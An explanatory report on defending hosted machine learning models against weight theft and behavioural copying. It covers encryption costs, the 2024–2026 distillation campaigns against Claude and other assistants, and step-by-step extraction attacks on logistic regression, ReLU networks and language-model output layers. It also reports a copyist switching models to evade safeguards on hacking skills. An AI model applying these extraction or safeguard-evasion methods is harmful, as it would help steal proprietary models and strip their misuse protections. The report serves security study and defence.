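# Protecting machine learning models delivered as a service, and why cryptographic defences cost so much

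## What the owner of a hosted model has to protect

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants. It turns an input, such as a photograph or a question in English, into numbers, combines these with the constants in a long series of multiplications and additions, and produces an output, such as a label or a reply. The constants, called weights, and the layout of the operations, called the architecture, together fully determine what the model computes. In training, a computer runs the function on many examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model on new inputs is called inference.

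The language models behind chat assistants read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The American research organisation RAND, in a 2024 report on the theft of weights, counts about four tokens to every three words. The models write a reply one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the weights. The largest models have from hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

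Few customers could train such a model, and many don't want to run one, so they use a hosted model. The provider, or a cloud company working for it, keeps the model on its own machines, and the customer sends queries over a network and pays for the answers. The customer's software communicates with the model through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format for requests and replies. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, describe this trade as machine learning as a service, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the sellers. The API passes only inputs and outputs, so the customer never sees the model's architecture or weights.

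### Weights and behaviour

The provider has to protect two assets, either of which an attacker may want to copy. One is the weights, which are stored as files of numbers. They are the product of all the data, computing time and engineering improvements that went into training. RAND focused on the weights because a thief who has them needs only the hardware for inference and the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. The thief can then use the model without the provider's restrictions or monitoring.

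The other asset is the model's functional behaviour, the mapping from inputs to answers that customers pay for. It is a separate asset because different weights can produce the same behaviour. Take a toy model that multiplies its input by 2, replaces the result with zero if it is negative, and multiplies what remains by 3. A second toy model multiplies by 6, applies the same rule about negative numbers, and multiplies by 1. For an input of 5 both return 30, and for an input of −5 both return 0. In symbols,

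3 · max(0, 2x) = 1 · max(0, 6x) for every x.

The two models have no weights in common, yet a customer could not tell which one was behind the interface, however many queries they sent. Real neural networks contain many units of roughly this kind, which an engineer can rescale or reorder in similar ways, so an enormous number of different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. A model with a different architecture can also closely approximate that behaviour.

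A model's behaviour can be copied more or less closely. *Model Privacy* (Wang, Yang and Ding, 2025) measures the theft by a loss ℓ(f̂ₙ, f\*), the distance between the provider's model f\* and the copy f̂ₙ that an attacker builds from n queries and their answers. The attacker chooses which distance matters. An attacker who wants only the model's skill at one task can ignore all inputs outside that task, so a copy that is poor overall may still be good enough. The provider would like to defend the model on the whole range of inputs, and so measures the theft over all of them.

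Someone who steals a model's weights can also reproduce its behaviour, but copying the behaviour doesn't generally reveal the weights, except in very simple models. If a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the query (1, 0) returns w₁ and the query (0, 1) returns w₂. More generally, *Securing machine learning models* (Goss, Jackson and Skryzalin, 2020), a report from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, states that n answers are enough to reconstruct every parameter of a linear regression with n input numbers.

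### Who can reach what

The adversary with the least access is a customer with an ordinary account, who sees only the model's answers. The customer can choose queries, keep the replies and train another model on them to copy the original's behaviour. This is called distillation when the provider consents and extraction when it does not. Knowing the provider's architecture or having some training data from elsewhere helps the attacker, as Wang and colleagues note.

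The host is in a very different position. The host is anyone with privileged access to the machine that holds the weights, such as an administrator at the cloud company, an employee of the provider, or an intruder who has taken over either one's account. Cohere sells hosted language models, and its *Security Model* documentation says that without special hardware, the supplier of the infrastructure can read anything in the host machine's memory. So the host can get the weights, and with them the model's behaviour. RAND lists 38 routes to stolen weights, including cracked passwords, bribery and an armed break-in, and the experts it interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. The list also includes extraction and distillation, but on those the experts agreed mainly that they were uncertain.

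An on-premises customer runs the model in their own building or cloud account. Businesses with sensitive data have good reason to ask for this, and NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture for model vendors who want to offer it. This is the hardest case for the vendor because both assets are within the customer's reach. The customer owns the machine, can open it, and can send as many queries as the hardware can handle without the provider monitoring them. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that around 60% of providers who ship whole models protect them with licences or encryption, but it still rates the models as being at high risk because a motivated attacker can crack the copy they hold.

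Hosting is already a defence, because customers never receive a copy of the model to run on their own premises. Goss and colleagues call restricted access a "first line of defense" and add a second restriction, limiting the visible effects of the model's predictions so that outsiders have less to learn from. Zhao and colleagues also credit the closed interface with some inherent protection, because the provider can monitor queries, alter outputs and decide who gets an account. A frontier model's size helps a little too, because an unauthorised transfer of terabytes of weights is easier to notice than the theft of a short document.

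Hosting a model cannot hide its behaviour, because that behaviour is what customers are buying. Goss and colleagues assume that a protected model must still give roughly the right output for any legitimate input, so an adversary can always collect outputs for inputs of their choosing. Because most machine learning models are "learnable, almost by definition", they think the best anyone can hope for is to make the model "as much of a black box as possible". Even perfect secrecy about the weights would not limit what a customer can learn by querying the model.

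### Encryption in storage, in transit and in use

Encryption turns data into ciphertext, a scrambled form that is unreadable without the key. Providers can encrypt a model at three points, with far more overhead at some than at others.

Encryption in storage protects the weights while they are on a disk. The machine decrypts them when it loads the model and can then answer any number of queries, so this encryption adds almost no computation per query. Encryption in transit protects the query and the answer as they cross the network, usually with TLS, the protocol that also protects ordinary web pages. It takes little computation because each message contains only a small amount of text. Both are routine, but neither protects the model from the host. As Goss and colleagues explain, an encrypted file of parameters has to be decrypted into memory before the model can run, and an administrator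 who can start the program can inspect that memory while it runs.

Closing this gap requires encryption in use, which protects the weights during computation. This is difficult because inference consists of arithmetic on the weights, and an ordinary processor needs their actual values. One approach changes the mathematics so that the machine multiplies and adds ciphertexts and never holds the real values. Each of the billions of operations behind a token then becomes a much larger operation on encrypted data, and the provider pays for the extra computation on every query. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that homomorphic encryption, the best-known technique of this sort, had not matured enough for the scale and speed that AI inference needs. The other approach lets the processor decrypt the weights, but only inside a region of hardware that the machine's owner and operating system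 cannot read. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which summarises that joint work, describes a design in which the weights stay encrypted until they reach a small trusted loading program. The weights are then unencrypted while the chip works on them, so their protection depends on how well the hardware isolates that region.

Most research on encrypted inference aims to protect the customer's data rather than the provider's model. In a common design, the customer encrypts an input such as a medical record, the provider runs its model on the ciphertext, and the customer decrypts the result. The provider learns nothing about the patient, but the model's weights remain unencrypted on the provider's machine, where a dishonest administrator could copy them as easily as before. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Information Laundering for Model Privacy*, distinguish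 data privacy from model privacy, by which they mean protecting a finished model that outsiders may query. Goss and colleagues found that many protocols for splitting a computation among several parties focus on the user's input, although they often give the model's parameters some protection as a by-product. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat confidential data and confidential models as independent goals that need separate designs, even when one system serves both.

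Hiding the model also raises a problem about keys that hiding the data does not. If a provider encrypts its weights and runs the model on someone else's machine, the answer comes out encrypted too. In every homomorphic scheme that Goss and colleagues considered, the key that decrypts the answer also decrypts the weights. A provider using a cloud host can keep the key and decrypt each answer before passing it on. The scheme fails for an on-premises customer who wants to read answers without calling the provider, because that customer would need the key and could use it to decrypt the weights.

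### Three families of defence

The defences against copying fall into three families. Cryptographic encapsulation keeps the weights or the computation encrypted to everyone outside a boundary, which may be mathematical or a sealed region of a chip. Authentication checks that a user, a device or a copy of the model is authorised, and it includes monitoring accounts for suspicious patterns of queries. Statistical obfuscation coarsens, perturbs or withholds parts of the answers so that a copyist can learn less from them. All three act before or during the theft. *Identifying Appropriate Intellectual Property Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models* (Lederer, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) classes access control as proactive in this sense. It classes as reactive those methods, such as hidden marks, that an owner uses afterwards to prove that somebody else's model is a copy.

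The same questions apply to each defence: whom does it stop, what does it add to the cost of a query, and what does it do to the answers that honest customers get? The last of these has a formal version. If an honest customer sends queries X₁ to Xₙ and a defence M turns the true answers f\*(Xᵢ) into altered answers Ỹᵢ, then Wang and colleagues define the utility loss as

uₙ(M) = E[ (1/n) Σ ℓ_U(f\*(Xᵢ), Ỹᵢ) ],

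where E denotes the expected value and ℓ_U is a measure of how much a given error matters to that customer. In words, it is the average damage per answer. A provider that returned pure random noise would be perfectly safe from extraction and would have nothing to sell, which is why they compare defences only at an equal level of utility loss.

Goss and colleagues asked nearly the same questions in 2020, which they called security, computational complexity and correctness. Their example is an email company that wants a third-party cloud to screen attachments without learning the filter's parameters. If the protected service costs more than buying its own machine, the company will buy the machine instead of using the cloud.

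They judged that the cryptographic methods were either not yet feasible or needed more computing power than anyone could reasonably deploy. The fastest homomorphic schemes they cite took about 10 milliseconds per addition or multiplication and generally handled only single bits. At that speed, a billion consecutive steps would take nearly four months. They also tested multi-party computation, in which several machines compute jointly on numbers that none of them can see whole. A minimal program that shared one secret integer and then revealed it took 384 seconds. Almost all of that time went into preparation, which did not grow much with the amount of work. A run with 10 multiplications took 482 seconds in total, and a run with 1,000 took 480. But a run with 100 nested evaluations of the sigmoid, a function common in neural networks, failed at run time, which normally meant that the machine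 had run out of resources. All the parties were processes on a single computer, so these times exclude the network delay of a real deployment.

The alternatives the report examines take little computation but give weak protection. Code obfuscation replaces a program with an equivalent one that is harder to read. In mixed Boolean arithmetic, a programmer can write x + y as (x XOR y) + 2(x AND y), where XOR and AND work on the binary digits, and repeat such substitutions until the original formula is hard to recognise. The result runs at a tolerable speed, but many of the tools that obfuscate code can also reverse the process, and the report concludes that such methods "cannot stop a determined adversary". It still proposes improvements to mixed Boolean arithmetic, as one layer of defence among several. The report has no chapter on sealed hardware, which avoids arithmetic on ciphertext, and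 its cryptographic timings date from 2020.

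## What a copy costs and what protection is worth

Whether a defence is worth its price depends on how much a copy would hurt the owner. In its simplest form, the owner's decision is an inequality. A defence pays if

(p₀ − p₁) · L > N · c + D + H.

L is the owner's loss from a successful copy, and p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a successful copy in a given year without and with the defence. On the right, N is the number of queries in that year and c is the extra computing cost of each. D is the cost of added delay, and H is the profit lost when honest customers get worse answers and leave.

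Suppose a copy of its model would cost a provider $100 million, and a defence cuts the yearly chance of one from 30% to 10%. The defence then reduces the expected loss by $20 million a year. If the provider answers a billion queries a year, it can spend at most 2 cents more on each, even if no customer notices the defence. If an ordinary query costs 1 cent to compute, a defence that adds 5% to that would cost $500,000 a year, far less than the $20 million it saves. One that makes every query a thousand times as expensive would cost almost $10 billion a year.

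The left side counts only the copying that the defence prevents. Encrypting the weights does not stop a customer from copying the model by collecting its answers, so against that customer p₁ equals p₀ and the defence is worth nothing. L is the hardest term to estimate because it depends on what a rival could do without copying. If a rival could build an equally good model without the owner's answers, at about the same cost, preventing the copy would save the owner very little.

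### The attacker's calculation

Wang and colleagues, whose measure of utility loss is one way to think about H, also formalise the attacker's side. Their attacker can learn a function in two ways: by gathering observations from the world, or by sending queries to someone who already has a good model. Wang and colleagues define attack strength as the cost of the first divided by the cost of the second:

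attack strength = lim inf (ε → 0) of [n_nature(ε) · c_nature] / [n_steal(ε) · c_steal].

Here ε is the error the attacker will tolerate in the copy, n is the number of examples needed to get the expected error down to ε, and c is the cost of one example. The limit means the attacker demands an ever more exact copy. Stealing is cheaper if the strength is above 1, and they call an attack "potent" if the strength is infinite.

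The simplest case is a linear function. If the provider's model is a + bx and the attacker knows its form, two exact answers are enough to find a and b, however small the allowed error ε is. Observations from the world contain random noise. If its variance is σ², the expected squared error of a line fitted to n observations shrinks in proportion to σ²/n, so an attacker who relies on observations needs a number proportional to 1/ε. If σ² and the constant of proportionality are both 1, an error of 0.01 takes 100 observations and an error of 0.0001 takes 10,000. If an observation costs the same as a query, stealing is 50 times cheaper in the first case and 5,000 times cheaper in the second. This ratio grows without limit as ε shrinks, so the attack is potent.

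In practice, a copyist stops once the copy is good enough to use or sell, so the relevant ratio is finite and depends heavily on the two prices. Large neural networks also can't be copied with two queries. Copying a small model can still be cheap. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 attack that copied a classifier of handwritten digits with 100 queries, for less than a dollar. In their own experiments on text classifiers built from language models, an attacker facing no defence needed only 5% as many queries as the original training set had examples. However, a classifier only picks one label from a short list, so there is much less to copy than in a chat assistant.

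### The campaigns of 2024 to 2026

The largest known attempts to copy chat assistants became public in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges (a query and its reply) with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the three companies allegedly used proxy services that resell it. That month, according to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect its models' answers.

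Later counts were much larger. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to US lawmakers in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with the technology company Alibaba. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) then described campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gave counts for five of them.

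| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February 2026 | Exchanges disclosed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million (May to July) |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
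| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |

The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times February's total. This sum excludes the June letter's figure for Alibaba, which covers some of the same weeks. Some of the growth may reflect better detection. Not every exchange became training material. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already harvested. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days, presented the replies as the work of its own Kimi model, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

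All these counts come from the records of Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter because it used the February disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. Anthropic says it identified the companies by matching network addresses, payment methods and details attached to the requests, some of which fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also detected MiniMax's campaign while it was under way, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

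Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made the same accusation on September 8 in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said the campaigns had begun by late 2024. The targets were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. They also called the $5.6 million training cost in DeepSeek's V3 technical report misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation.

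The advisory's list of distilled models doesn't fit its dates. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and another model, R1, which came out in early 2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those in August and September 2025. They can't have helped train the original R1, and could at most have contributed to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The error doesn't disprove the campaign, but it is a reason to be careful with the advisory's details.

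China's government rejected the accusation. Associated Press' *China hits back at U.S. claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited the country's progress to its own technological strength, and that the ministry urged the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. Tian is right that the whole industry uses distillation, and Anthropic concedes this, but his reply does not address the dispute over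 permission and false identities. Anthropic's September report later named SenseTime as well, as a buyer of harvested conversations.

### Pricing 16 million exchanges

February's total is enough for a rough estimate of what a campaign costs, though every other number in the estimate is an assumption. The first is the length of an exchange. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the openly published language model Olmo 3, assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay on the February disclosure. The second is the price, taken here as $25 per million tokens for everything the model reads and writes. That probably overstates the bill, because providers usually charge less for reading than for writing. The result is

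16 million × 10,000 tokens × $25 per million tokens = $4 million

at the low end, and $10 million at the high end. If the average exchange had only 1,000 tokens, the bill would fall to $400,000.

The copyists may have paid much less than the list price. Uren reports that Chinese users can get Claude on the grey market for 70 to 90% below official prices. The resellers collect free sign-up credits in bulk, split one subscription among many users and sell records of their customers' conversations to model developers. At those discounts, the bill falls to between $400,000 and $3 million.

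Suppose a frontier model costs $500 million to train, including experiments and failed runs. At list price, the answers would cost 0.8% to 2% of the training budget. If training cost $100 million, they would cost 4% to 10%.

These percentages make copying look cheaper than it is, because the copyist still needs a capable model of its own to train on the answers, and the chips and staff to do it. A fair comparison would set the price of the answers against the cost of the work they replace, such as hiring experts to write solutions or running the copyist's own model until it finds good ones. In its letter to lawmakers, Anthropic went much further, claiming that the Alibaba campaign turned hundreds of billions of dollars of American investment into a subsidy for competitors. That sum covers a whole industry's spending, including its data centres, and no set of answers could replace most of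 it.

At the assumed price, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February would cost between $37,500 and $94,000, less than 2% of the $5.6 million quoted for DeepSeek. Adding this would hardly change the total, though DeepSeek may have sent far more queries to other American models. The agencies' objection is stronger if "true cost" means what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data by itself.

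### How much copying saves

Some researchers doubt that copying a model saves much. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) divides the cost of a model into collecting inputs, labelling them and training. The victim's service does only the labelling, so the attacker must still find inputs that resemble those the model will receive in use, and pay for training.

Their main example was CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories. Commercial services would label the whole set for $2,000 to $2,400. An attacker with no photographs can generate artificial images as queries, but the method they examined needs 20 million of them, so it saves money only if each answer costs less than about a hundredth of a cent ($2,400 ÷ 20 million). An attacker who already has 3,000 suitable photographs breaks even at up to 80 cents an answer. A copy made with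 no more than 10% of the original training images was 79% accurate, and one made with half of them was 92% accurate, compared with 96% for the original model.

The copies also did almost as well when Shafran and colleagues trained them on the true labels instead of the victim's answers. In that setting the victim served only as a labelling service, and others might have charged less. They concluded that people often exaggerate the practical threat, except in fields such as medicine, where labels are expensive.

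Chat assistants look more like the exception. Amazon charged about 4 cents to label a photograph, but an answer from Claude may be a working program that would take an engineer hours to write. An attacker still needs good inputs, but the accused companies had an unusual supply of them. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi gave Claude conversations that their users had had with the companies' own models. It suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial partly to gather such material from developers abroad. A company with millions of users collects realistic inputs in the course of its business, so Shafran and colleagues' argument applies better to an attacker who starts with no data.

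Writing about language models in Interconnects, Lambert judged that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. He considered Moonshot's and MiniMax's use more substantial, estimating it at 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in the set of example answers used to train Olmo 3. But volume is a crude measure of benefit, because a stronger model's answers sometimes worsen the model trained on them, for reasons researchers can't easily predict. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the kinds of attempt that succeed. The attempts have to come from the model being trained, so bought answers can't replace most of that computation. Lambert thought Anthropic's concern was fair, but he did not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' results.

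His estimate for DeepSeek is now out of date, because Anthropic's September count, over just two weeks, was about 80 times the February total. The point about reinforcement learning does not depend on volume and still stands. The US agencies inferred the opposite from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, concluding that distillation is the core of these companies' development and not a supplement. Scale shows that the companies found the answers worth collecting, but not how good their models would have been without them. Anthropic offers some evidence on that point, reporting that in its own experiments distillation brought significant gains in coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. Training the same model with and without Claude's answers, at equal total cost, would measure the saving that matters for L.

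### The copyist as a customer

The inequality at the start of this section left out one cost to the provider. A copyist pays for queries, often a great many of them, and a provider that turns copyists away loses the income. If R is the profit that they would have brought in, the condition becomes

(p₀ − p₁) · L > N · c + D + H + R.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a rough indication of the size of this term. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that Anthropic said it had given up a meaningful amount of revenue, on trillions of tokens, by refusing distillers' traffic. Anthropic added that the industry's incentives tend to favour doing nothing, since defences are expensive and distillers pay. It also acknowledged that some honest developers had to change their software and that its filters wrongly block a small share of legitimate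 requests. In return, early evidence suggested that distillers were collecting 90 to 99% less data, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026).

At the $25 price assumed above, a trillion tokens is worth $25 million in sales. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, at 10,000 tokens each, would come to about 1.5 trillion tokens and $38 million. R is smaller than that because the provider saves the computing cost of the answers it refuses to give. R could even be negative. Some of the accounts ran on stolen credit cards or free credits, and the NSA, CISA and FBI describe teams of developers sharing premium subscriptions that the copyists had bought in bulk. A flat-rate subscription that a whole team uses constantly may cost the provider more than it brings in. The conflict of interest is greatest with copyists who pay full price for every token.

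A provider also has reason to spend too little on defence, because much of the benefit goes to others. Anthropic argues that a copied model lacks the original's safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking, and most of that harm would fall on people outside the company. A copyist can also switch to a less protected model. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from its Fable model, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff judged weaker. Zhipu still got answers from a strong model, so Anthropic's defence of Fable prevented only part of the loss that a new competitor would cause.

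## How a model is copied through its answers

Someone trying to copy a model through an ordinary account can only send queries and read the answers. Their success depends on the size of the model, how much detail each answer contains, and what they would accept as a copy.

### Weights, agreement and accuracy

The most ambitious goal is to recover the weights, apart from differences such as the scaling or order of units that don't change the model's function. An attacker who only wants to copy the behaviour can measure success by fidelity, which is agreement with the original's answers, or by accuracy, which is how well the copy does the original's task (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

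Suppose the original labels 90 of 100 photographs correctly. A copy that matches the original's label on every photograph, mistakes included, has 100% agreement and 90% accuracy. Another copy correctly labels the ten photographs the original got wrong but mislabels five of the others. Its accuracy is 95%, yet it agrees with the original on only 85 photographs. A company that wants to sell photo labels would prefer the more accurate copy. A spammer who wants to test messages in private against a copy of a spam filter needs high agreement, because the copy must make the same mistakes as the filter.

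Even very close agreement between a copy's answers and the original's does not show that the two models have the same weights. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) copied a face recogniser with 412,160 unknown parameters by solving 41,216 equations, a tenth of the number needed to determine them. Many other sets of weights would have fitted those equations as well, but the copy's probabilities differed from the original's by only around a thousandth.

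### Solving for the weights

For the simplest models, a copyist can calculate the weights directly. Logistic regression estimates the probability p of one of two outcomes. With two inputs, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)),

where w₁ and w₂ are weights and b is a constant called the bias. The formula squeezes a weighted sum into the range from 0 to 1, and the copyist can reverse it:

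ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b.

Each answer therefore gives one linear equation. There are three unknowns, so three well-chosen queries are enough.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Answer p | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.3775 | −0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8176 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1824 | −1.5 |

The query (0, 0) gives b = −0.5. Subtracting this from the other two results gives w₁ = 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 and w₂ = −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. The copyist now has the whole model and can use it without paying for more queries.

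Tramèr and colleagues introduced this attack on commercial prediction services in 2016. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, so copying it takes d + 1 answers. Their test models needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than 10 cents at Google's prices. The number of queries does not depend on how much training data the owner paid for. On Amazon's service, they copied a classifier of handwritten digits in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy matched the original on every input they tested. They ran these attacks on models they had trained in their own accounts.

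The attack needs an interface that returns precise probabilities, as the services of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all did at the time. If the interface returns only a label, the copyist learns whether the weighted sum is positive or negative but not how large it is. Tramèr and colleagues could still copy models behind such interfaces, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

A hidden layer, which is a layer of units between the input and the output, also makes the problem harder because the equations are no longer linear. The copyist has to guess the weights and adjust them until they fit the answers, much as in ordinary training. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknowns, 1,112 queries produced 98.2% agreement on test data, and 11,125 queries produced 99.96%. But the resulting weights can fit the answers well and still differ from the original's.

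### Following the bends in a small network

A unit that replaces a negative sum with zero, like those in the toy models earlier, is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, recovered the weights of ReLU networks by treating them like the secret key of a cipher. Their method relies on the fact that the output of such a network changes at a constant rate until some unit switches on or off, at which point the rate changes abruptly. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

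f(x₁, x₂) = 3 · max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ − 1) + max(0, x₁ + x₂).

At the point (1, 1), the unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 is at the boundary between off and on, while the other unit stays on. The copyist changes one input at a time by a tiny amount and records how fast the output changes. On the side where the switching unit is off, the rates are 1 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. On the side where it is on, they are 7 and −2. The other unit contributes equally to both sides, so subtracting the rates removes its contribution and leaves 6 and −3. The switching unit's weights must therefore be in the ratio 2 to −1. If the weights are taken as 2 and −1, the bias must be −1, because the weighted sum plus the bias is zero at (1, 1).

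The copyist cannot tell 2, −1 and −1 from 4, −2 and −2, but the next layer can compensate for the difference in scale. The copyist does need the right sign, because reversing all three numbers would make the unit switch on for the wrong inputs. In some shallow networks, a few more queries are enough to determine the sign. In the general case, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had to try combinations of signs, and a layer of 64 units has 2⁶⁴ of them, or about 18 billion billion.

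To find a bend, the attacker picks a line segment in the input space and compares the output's rate of change along it at its two ends. If the rates differ, the segment crosses a bend, which the attacker can locate by repeatedly halving the interval. Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights, they can calculate that layer's outputs and start on the next layer.

Their largest network had about 100,000 parameters (weights and biases) in a single hidden layer. They recovered it in under an hour with about 3 million (2^21.5) queries, or 30 per parameter. The worst error in the copy's output was about 2⁻²⁵, or 0.00000003. They assumed that the copyist knows the architecture, can send any numbers as input, and receives the output at full precision.

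Deeper networks were harder to copy than some headline results suggested. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) replaced guessing signs with a polynomial-time method, whose running time grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each extra unit. It reports a test on an image classifier with eight hidden layers and 1.2 million parameters, which took 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. But Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Navigating the Deep* that the test assumed the copyist already had every weight except for its sign, and that the existing method for recovering the unsigned weights failed in practice beyond the third layer. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) similarly criticises earlier work for recovering either part of a model or models trained on random data. Carlini, Jagielski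 and Mironov, however, say their largest network was trained on handwritten digits.

Liu and colleagues then carried out the first complete recovery of a network in polynomial time using only queries and numerical answers. Their networks had eight hidden layers, but in the main results each layer had only eight units. The copy's output was within 0.04% of the original's on 73% of the input space.

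### Working from labels alone

An interface that returns only "cat" or "dog" hides the rates of change, but an attacker can still find the boundary where the label changes. They take two inputs with different labels and repeatedly halve the distance between them while keeping their labels different. In a ReLU network, this boundary is made of flat pieces and bends where a unit switches on or off.

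In the example above, suppose the label is "cat" when f is greater than 2 and "dog" otherwise. The boundary passes through (1, 1) and bends there. The directions perpendicular to its two pieces are (1, 1) and (7, −2), the same numbers as before. The boundary's shape reveals the directions of these arrows but not their lengths, so the copyist can't simply subtract one from the other. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) proves that one bend does not generally determine a unit's weights. It also proves that two distinct bends from the same first-layer unit do determine them, up to scale and sign, if the model has at least three inputs and the measurements are exact.

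*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presents the first method of this kind and reports extracting a network with 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core, but the method's running time grows exponentially. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024) reduces this to polynomial time, although its experiments on recovering signs in trained networks rely on access to the model's internals.

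Ito, Miura and Todo (September 2026) were the first to fully recover trained deep networks from labels alone, in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*. Their networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 units and classified small images of digits or clothing. To determine a unit's sign, they compared the two perpendiculars at each bend. The unit contributes its weights only on the side where it is on, so over about 50 bends the perpendiculars on that side show a stronger statistical relation to those weights. The copyist has already found these bends, so this step needs no extra queries.

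Ito and colleagues recovered every unit except those that were on for at most 1% of random inputs. When tested on random noise, the copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% to 100% of inputs. Agreement on real pictures could be lower, because a unit that almost never responds to noise may respond to a picture of a shoe.

The method also takes a huge number of queries, about 5.3 billion for each of the smaller networks and 106 billion for each of the larger ones. Finding one bend and measuring the boundary on both sides of it took roughly 265,000 queries, because the copyist has to run a separate search for each of the image's 784 pixels. The smaller networks have only about 13,500 parameters, so each parameter took almost 400,000 queries, compared with 30 in the 2020 attack on full numerical outputs. At Google's 2016 minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries, copying one of the smaller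 networks, a digit classifier that a student could train on a laptop, would cost $2.7 million.

Results for larger networks cover only part of the problem. Tang, Chen and colleagues (*Normal Alignment*, 2026) recovered all 512 signs in an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 64 units, where an older method would have left 2⁵² combinations to try. However, they assumed that the copyist already knew the earlier layers and the unsigned weights of the current layer, and they calculated the perpendiculars from the model's own parameters.

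Biswas and colleagues also used information that no customer has, including the original model's internal values and some of its weights. When they withheld the weights from the step that determines signs, more of the signs came out wrong, but the finished copy still agreed closely with the original because later training had compensated for the errors. High agreement was therefore again poor evidence that the copy's weights were correct.

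### The last layer of a language model

None of these methods works on a large language model. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues list the reasons: it takes tokens as input, which a copyist can't change by a tiny amount; it uses units other than ReLUs and has components the attacks can't handle; it is far larger; and its outputs have limited precision. They therefore started from the output end, where the mathematics is simpler.

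The earlier layers of a language model turn the text so far into a hidden vector g, a list of h numbers. A fixed matrix W then turns g into a list z of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W · g.

A final formula converts the scores into probabilities. The vocabulary has many more tokens than the hidden vector has entries. In Meta's openly released Llama models, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, while h, the length of the hidden vector, is between 4,096 and 8,192.

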